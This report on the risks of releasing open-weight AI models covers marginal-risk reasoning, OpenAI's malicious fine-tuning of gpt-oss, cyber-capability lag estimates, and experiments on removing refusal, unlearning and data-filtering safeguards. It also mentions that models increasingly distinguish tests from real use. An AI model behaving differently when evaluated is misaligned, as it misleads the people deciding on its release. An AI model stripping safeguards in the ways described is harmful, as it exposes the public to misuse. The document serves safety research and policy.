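Whether a release looks dangerous depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose that an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success with a search engine, 5 percent with the best open model already available, and 6 percent with the best closed model if he can get round its safeguards. A new open model also gives him 6 percent. It adds four percentage points to what he could do with a search engine, one point to what he could do with the older open model, and nothing to what he could do with the closed one. If the closed model's developer would have caught him and closed his account, though, the comparison with the closed model is misleading. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

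Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer, because users can defeat the safeguards on closed models too. How often they do so has to be measured, and it probably differs between a patient professional and a teenager.

The added risk of releasing a model depends on what a likely attacker could use instead. If five comparable open models are already on Hugging Face, withholding a sixth deprives users of its benefits and hardly hinders an attacker. Withholding a model achieves the most when it is clearly stronger than any existing open model, and achieves less as other developers catch up. By this argument, most developers usually have little obligation to hold back, but the few with the strongest models have a considerable one.

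The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to testing, using the best closed models as the baseline. Releases that surpass those models would face the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Releases that match them would undergo standardised tests, and those well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This saves small developers a lot of work. The drawback is that an open model can be well below the closed frontier and still be far more capable than anything an attacker could previously run without supervision.

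### Small steps on a rising baseline

Suppose five developers publish one after another, and each release raises the existing risk by 10 percent. All five can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Together they raise the risk by about 61 percent, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. Each release also adds more risk than the one before. If the risk starts at 100, the first release adds 10 and the fifth adds nearly 15.

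Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer who compares a new model with last month's will keep finding a small increase in risk, and nobody is responsible for the total. Company policies can allow the same gradual increase if they let a developer relax its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model. Using the most capable closed models as the baseline has a similar weakness. If open models always trail closed ones by six months, every open release will appear to add little risk, however dangerous both kinds of model become.

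Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that defences may improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their fifth step. If better defences reduce the risk by 8 percent after each of the five releases, the total rises by about 6 percent instead of 61. That reply is stronger for software than for biology, where, as Amodei points out, defences take years. It also assumes that someone does the defensive work.

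They can also reply that the calculation is correct but gives no single developer much reason to stop. If the third developer abstains and the other four each still add 10 percent, the total rises by 46 percent. If the fourth developer would have reached the same level of ability anyway, the third's abstention changes only when that level is reached. This seems right, but it is an argument for agreeing on a limit together rather than for having no limit.

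The community could set a limit by keeping the marginal method but fixing the date of the baseline. If it agreed that no release should raise the risk more than 25 percent above its level in a chosen year, the first two releases in the example would pass and the third would not, even though the third raises the risk only 10 percent above the second. Developers would need a shared way to measure risk, which they don't yet have for most kinds of misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also proposes evaluating a model again after release when specified changes occur, since a comparison at launch cannot show how much harm the model will eventually do.

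Others would add an absolute ceiling on the capabilities of openly released models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and gives the example of someone fine-tuning an open model on virology papers. A ceiling keeps small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely, because it applies however little each release adds. But a developer who observes it alone, after an equivalent model is already available, forgoes the benefits of release and protects nobody. The marginal comparison is therefore still the better guide to what one developer's restraint would achieve, while the ceiling is a better rule for a group that can still act together.

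### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI researchers raised the problem of accumulation in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study that otherwise relied on marginal risk. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Testing only the release version would have revealed little about what determined attackers could do, so the researchers acted as attackers themselves, using malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

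They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and work through specialist questions, some of which asked it to find errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden string.

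Wallace and colleagues then compared the result with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might extract from the public version by trickery.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models, and its clearest lead was in troubleshooting 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written from their own work and could not find online. Even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open models on that test by a statistically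 significant margin. On most of the biology tests, though, at least one existing open model matched or came close to the unmodified gpt-oss.

The cyber training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That might be workable for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably expose an intruder on a live system. Most of the model's failures came from weak general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches. This suggested that a better general-purpose model might do much better at hacking, even without special training.

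OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so it probably underrated them and exaggerated what gpt-oss added. It may also have underrated gpt-oss, because its training sets were small and its tools simple, and it did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work.

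The study also casts some doubt on a mild form of restraint, training on less biology data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding its own model safe to release, but it involved SecureBio and took outside advice, including from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score in its Capabilities Index, which provides a rough independent check. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 142.2 for the DeepSeek model in OpenAI's comparison and 145.8 for a Qwen3 reasoning model released eleven days before gpt-oss. These scores measure general ability and provide little evidence about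 weapons risk, but they are consistent with the claim that gpt-oss was not far ahead of its open rivals.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could make open models highly dangerous even if no single release clearly raised the danger, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

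### How far open models trail closed ones

A lag estimate is a cruder measurement. It is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also produced estimates. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers one, and Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) includes another.

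| Tester | Ability tested | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, via Kumari | Several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
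| Epoch AI | Overall capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

For the short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

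In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap in cyber ability therefore seems to have narrowed, although AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already used other organisations' data to put the general lag at 4 to 8 months. AISI also cautions that open models may not soon match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

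A joint test of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, suggested that its caution was reasonable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this shows a danger to small and poorly protected organisations more than to a bank.

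The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for judging how far behind Moonshot was, but it overstates what an ordinary attacker could get from the closed models' public versions, and so understates what K3's release might add for that attacker.

Epoch AI's estimate has a wide margin of error. It puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, but a four-month lag is still plausible because other companies passed GPT-5's score well before GPT-5.5 appeared. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 153.5 for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. GLM-5.1, also from April, scored 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5 from the previous August, so comparing those two would give a lag of eight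 months. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone covers nearly 11 points, more than the average gap.

Price also affects what a release adds, and a lag measured in months doesn't capture it. AISI calculated that one full-length attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these at the task, but many cheap attempts could make up for some of that.

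These lags estimate how much warning defenders get when closed developers keep their models closed. An open developer who withholds a model delays access only until another open developer publishes something as good, which can be a much shorter time. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model AISI had tested when it appeared in June 2026. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, it would probably have delayed open access to that level of ability by less than two months. The delay might still have been worthwhile if defenders had used it to fix the flaws that such a model can find.

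### GLM-5.3 and two different baselines

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, looks very different against each of the two available baselines. Kumari reports that in tests Anthropic published in September, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent), compared with 56 of 410 (14 percent) for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

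GLM-5.3 therefore added little to what closed frontier models could already do, but anyone could download it, while Mythos Preview was available only to selected users. It was also a substantial step beyond earlier open models. On another Anthropic benchmark, it took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.2 had always failed. Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploit on ExploitBench in the government test that July, though the two sets of testers may have run the benchmark differently. An attacker who can keep trying gains a good deal when a model goes from never succeeding to succeeding one time in eight.

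Anthropic also had researchers use the models on real software in isolated environments. One researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information about two known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. These demonstrations are more vivid than benchmark scores but harder to generalise from, because skilled people chose the targets and judged the results.

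Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if a free Chinese competitor looks dangerous. Z.ai also had a reason to make its model look powerful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, which delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work, advertised that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was above two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures. CAISI sells no models, though it is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by mid-September, about four months behind the American frontier, and Anthropic considered its own findings broadly consistent with that.

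In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Abdullahi attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model. According to Axios, Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A company could therefore have kept the underlying model and held back much of this ability by leaving out the practice. However, a well-equipped outsider might be able to add similar training to an open model whose developer had left it out. OpenAI tried this kind of training on gpt-oss and didn't improve it much, which suggests that the starting model has to be good enough for the training to work.

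These results also cast doubt on the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to vulnerability detection in 2024. They found no evidence that attackers were succeeding with open models, and assumed that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. There is now good evidence that an open model can find and exploit serious flaws. Benchmark scores don't measure how often criminals have done this with GLM-5.3, or how many flaws defenders have used it to close. Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, which gives some idea of how much defensive work such models can do.

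### Biology: from test scores to people

In biology, test scores are less directly connected to actual harm, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, two recent studies had found that language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle. If it isn't, an open model could score very well on biology questions and still add little risk.

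Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. They found no significant improvement on the primary outcome. This is better evidence than any benchmark because random assignment let them compare what similar people achieved with and without the models.

A null result doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than the trial's, that 5 percent of novices complete a difficult procedure unaided and 10 percent complete it with AI help. A trial with 100 people in each group would fail to detect that difference about three times out of four. When successes are rare, a clear answer requires either a very large trial or a very large effect.

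The trial also measured how much AI helps, which is an upper limit on what one more open release could add. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices no real help, publishing the weights of a similar model cannot have made novices much more dangerous. This reasoning does not cover the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer, or trained biologists, who already have the manual skills novices lack and might gain more from good advice.

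Closed developers had already become less confident by then. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Users of an open model can remove many such safeguards, and some open models have weaker ones to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. If later models do help novices, safeguards may make the public versions of closed models much less helpful to them than test scores suggest. An open model of equal ability would then add a lot of risk, even though it did not advance the frontier.

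### Testing a model that anyone can change

Developers mostly test open-weight models with methods designed for closed models, whose owners decide what the public can do with them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) from the policy research organisation RAND, argues that these tests fail to account for the particular risks of published weights. It proposes four approaches suited to those risks, which it calls "proportional evaluation".

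*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a published model's worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, because anyone can alter the model. OpenAI's study shows that a developer can do this before release, but OpenAI used its best internal training methods and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. A university group could not repeat that for every model, which is a good reason to reserve the most expensive tests for releases near the frontier.

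A fair marginal comparison would go further than OpenAI did and give the rival models the same harmful training. That would multiply the cost, and no single developer has much reason to pay it. A government institute or shared testing body could do the work once for everyone and publish the baseline, but it would have to repeat the work as models and tools improved. Bengio and colleagues also describe a newer problem, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The testing body would have to watch for this, because a model that behaves differently under test could make a release look safer than it is.

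Current practice falls far short of this. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their approaches, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still considers it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and suggests that developers have little incentive to disclose how they manage that risk. Many developers may be right that their own release adds almost no risk, but few have made the measurements others would need to check this.

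## Experiments on whether guardrails survive once weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so a safeguard in the weights has to withstand further training. The developer must finish the safeguard before release, but an attacker can keep trying to remove it indefinitely. Researchers therefore test a safeguard by training the model to misbehave and recording how long the safeguard lasts.

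Researchers usually report a safeguard's resistance to removal as a number of training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, and thousands of steps may take only minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors, accepts that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removal expensive or tedious enough to deter people.

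### Separate filters and refusal training

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate filters alongside their open models. These help a business prevent unwanted responses from its own customer chatbot, but they don't stop someone intent on misuse, who can switch them off.

Refusal training puts the safeguard inside the model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how well this safeguard lasts in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As released, the model resisted a standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into complying. After tampering, the jailbreaks succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on average across five kinds of attack. Earlier work had found that a few training steps could be enough to break such refusals.

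Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note in *A Few Steps Further* that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training is fragile because it mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.

### Unlearning, and training against simulated attacks

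Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge of one subject from a finished model. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on that subject and about as well as before on everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues compared two such methods, LLMU and RMU, with their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR starts by suppressing the dangerous subject. The developer then repeatedly simulates a short attack of 64 steps, measures what it achieved, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that a similar attack would achieve less, while penalising any loss of general ability. When the researchers trained the model to do as badly as possible on the dangerous text, it resisted only the first few steps of each attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. The model resisted for the whole simulated attack when they instead trained it to be as uncertain as possible about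 that text.

They measured the results with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work without directly asking for anything hazardous. They ran up to 26 attacks on each model, each 500 steps long by default. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25.

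| Safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The attacks restored 77 percent of the accuracy that LLMU had suppressed and 86 percent of what RMU had suppressed, but only 17 percent of what TAR had suppressed. In chemistry and cybersecurity, models protected by TAR still scored within four points of guessing after the attacks. However, TAR lowered the models' general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects, a loss that a developer with competitors would find hard to accept. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 62 or 64 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with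 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

### How a test can flatter a defence

Tamirisa and colleagues chose both the defence, TAR, and the attacks used to test it, adding some attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but other people still need to test the result. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence designed to turn a model's internal response to harmful text into random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes as minor as a different random seed in those tests overturned conclusions from the original evaluations.

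*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the different units may explain part of the gap. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

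Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps running the same attack for longer. They surveyed 15 defences, some meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour and others meant to make harmful training ruin the model for every purpose. All 15 assume some limit on the attacker, such as a maximum change to the weights or a short simulated attack, but nothing enforces that limit after release. They then applied six of the defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They ran the same attack on each at three levels of intensity and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the attack.

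All 72 runs on defended models ended with a more harmful model than the developer would have released. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small rise might not matter much in practice, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness.

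The exceptions included one defence, VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model but not on the other three. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it became less capable, which is partly what a defender wants. The attack was also deliberately simple, so a more inventive attacker might do better, and a defence that passes a 500-step test may just take longer to fail than the others.

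### Deep Ignorance

Filtering material out of the training data prevents the model from learning it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take longer than reviving knowledge it already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

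To remove text related to biological threats, the team flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 scientific documents. They discarded every flagged document from the main training set, 8.4 percent of the total. For the last stage of training, which used more specialised text, they tried two versions of the filter. The strict version again discarded every flagged document, about 9.4 percent. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and the team kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share discarded to about 5 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

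The team measured the models' remaining knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format that kept them from comparing the options. The team observed no loss from filtering on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

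The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after the main training lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

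Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier defences withstood, but running them is cheap. The attack used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing. They also describe the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues do, treating 10,000 steps as the most needed to recover the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

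O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. The makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and O'Brien's team thinks an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. More dangerous material could be even harder to collect. It is plausible that this difficulty would stop a lone amateur, but less plausible that it would stop a state laboratory, and the team did not test it. They published their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out.

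The models were also weak by the standards of their time. The team did not train them as chatbots and stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the original WMDP biology questions. As with other biology tests, the scores measure what a model doesn't know more directly than how much less dangerous it is.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without its abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well even though they had not learned the subject.

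Circuit breaking did better here because it stopped models from using the abstract. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. But none of the models, even those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model the right paper could also read it, so the model's extra help may be limited. That is reasonable when the abstract answers the question, but a long project requires someone to know what to look for, recognise which sources are sound and combine them. Experts search better than novices, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful than an unfiltered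 one, but the review identified no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology instead of accurate biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers.

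### Where filtering works

Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works less well on behaviour because a model can learn rudeness or compliance from almost anything, whereas it can learn an obscure fact about virology only from the few documents that contain it. A model may also need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

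The filter has to be broad, too. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss without noticeably weakening the model in biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that touched on the subject. That may explain the different results, but this is uncertain because developers seldom say how much they filtered. Broad filtering also discards many harmless documents, and standard tests may not detect what the model loses. Filters also have to work in every language in the training data.

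Cybersecurity is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. According to the review, it is an open question whether filtering can limit attackers without also limiting defenders. Filtering the initial training data would also do little to stop a model from gaining skills through later practice, as GLM-5.3 did.

### Open biological models

Some of the clearest examples of deliberately filtering training data come from models that biologists use to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. These models learn from gene or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and developers typically publish their weights. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of their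 protein model's training data. They reported that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

Later researchers tested whether such gaps last. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes testing the seven-billion-parameter Evo 2 before and after further training, on tasks that include predicting a virus's virulence. James Black and colleagues, whose work Maiwald and colleagues summarise, found that further training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. But they could not say how much of the filter's effect this reversed, because nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

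Maiwald and colleagues solved that problem by training both kinds of model themselves. They followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, filtering out viral proteins made the model worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered model improved with size only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered one, compared with 99 percent as much for other proteins. This is encouraging for developers of large models, since filtering might remove more capability from their models than these small experiments suggest.

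However, the effect was uneven. At the largest size, retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, while mutation prediction for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A developer that judged its filter by the average could therefore fail to notice that it had barely affected predictions for a dangerous group of viruses.

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The amount of computing needed rose faster than model size. The three-billion-parameter model is 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter one but took at least 30 times as much computing to restore. If that trend continued, a model a hundred times larger than the largest one might cost between $10,000 and $70,000 to restore. This estimate is a crude extrapolation, but it is far below the million-dollar budget that OpenAI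 assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss.

Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so a shortage of data does not protect these models in the way O'Brien and colleagues hope it will protect language models. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models, and they found some support for controlling data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it generally did not make up the loss by learning from the others. Restricting data about a particular family might therefore hold back models in that area, but the people who run the databases would have to impose the restrictions.

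The study is limited because the team trained only one model of each kind, used a single design and stopped well short of ESM-2's full training. It also measured actual harm only indirectly. The researchers withheld their weights, their filtered data and the code that restored the lost ability.

### What a developer can do alone

These experiments show that a willing developer has more control over its own release than the usual complaint that safeguards can be removed implies. It can decide what the model learns without anyone's permission. If it filters the training data thoroughly, people who lack the data, skill or patience to retrain the model will probably get less help from it with dangerous tasks. A well-funded group can still restore the ability and publish the retrained model.

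A newer approach might let developers show restraint while giving up less. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so the developer can remove that part before publishing. The developer could then give the complete version to vetted researchers and release the reduced one to everybody else. A team led by Ethan Roland has studied this approach in models of up to five billion parameters.

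The researchers in these experiments measured whether an attacker could change their model. They had already decided to filter and had no customers to disappoint. None of the experiments included a second developer, so the results provide no evidence about whether a rival would choose to filter too.

Developers' reports don't suggest that the more demanding methods have become common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the gpt-oss documentation included tests of what happens after tampering. Developers may have taken steps they didn't document, but the paper also notes that private companies have little incentive to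 develop robust safeguards for open models.

A developer willing to filter its training data only if its rivals do the same would also need to check that they had. The review describes cryptographic proofs that could show a developer left certain data out of training without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes too much computing to be practical.

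## Developers who held a model back, and what others did next

Evidence about whether developers follow each other's restraint has to come from real releases. Since 2019, several developers have announced they were holding back a model because it might be dangerous. The relevant facts in each case are what the developer withheld and why, how long the restriction lasted, when someone else published an equivalent model, and whether anyone copied the decision.

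These cases are a skewed sample because outsiders know about them only through developers' announcements, and a company that announces its caution also advertises how powerful its model is. Outsiders have no record to study when a laboratory quietly drops a model after finding a dangerous ability, or publishes a dangerous model without testing it. The known cases can show that restraint sometimes spreads, but not how often. They are also not independent, since they involve the same few companies and people.

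### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually coherent English for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce what it had withheld.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The final release probably added little danger, since readers in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

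Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he expected that someone would eventually build a model that was, and he wanted developers to have accepted some norms of caution by then. If outsiders immediately undid a laboratory's first attempt at restraint, other laboratories would have less reason to try. His copy was also weaker than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it.

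In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's restriction had lasted about six months before someone published a model of the same size. Leahy's cooperation could not prevent this once two other people disagreed. The unilateralist's curse predicts that outcome, though it concerns harmful releases and this one may well have been harmless.

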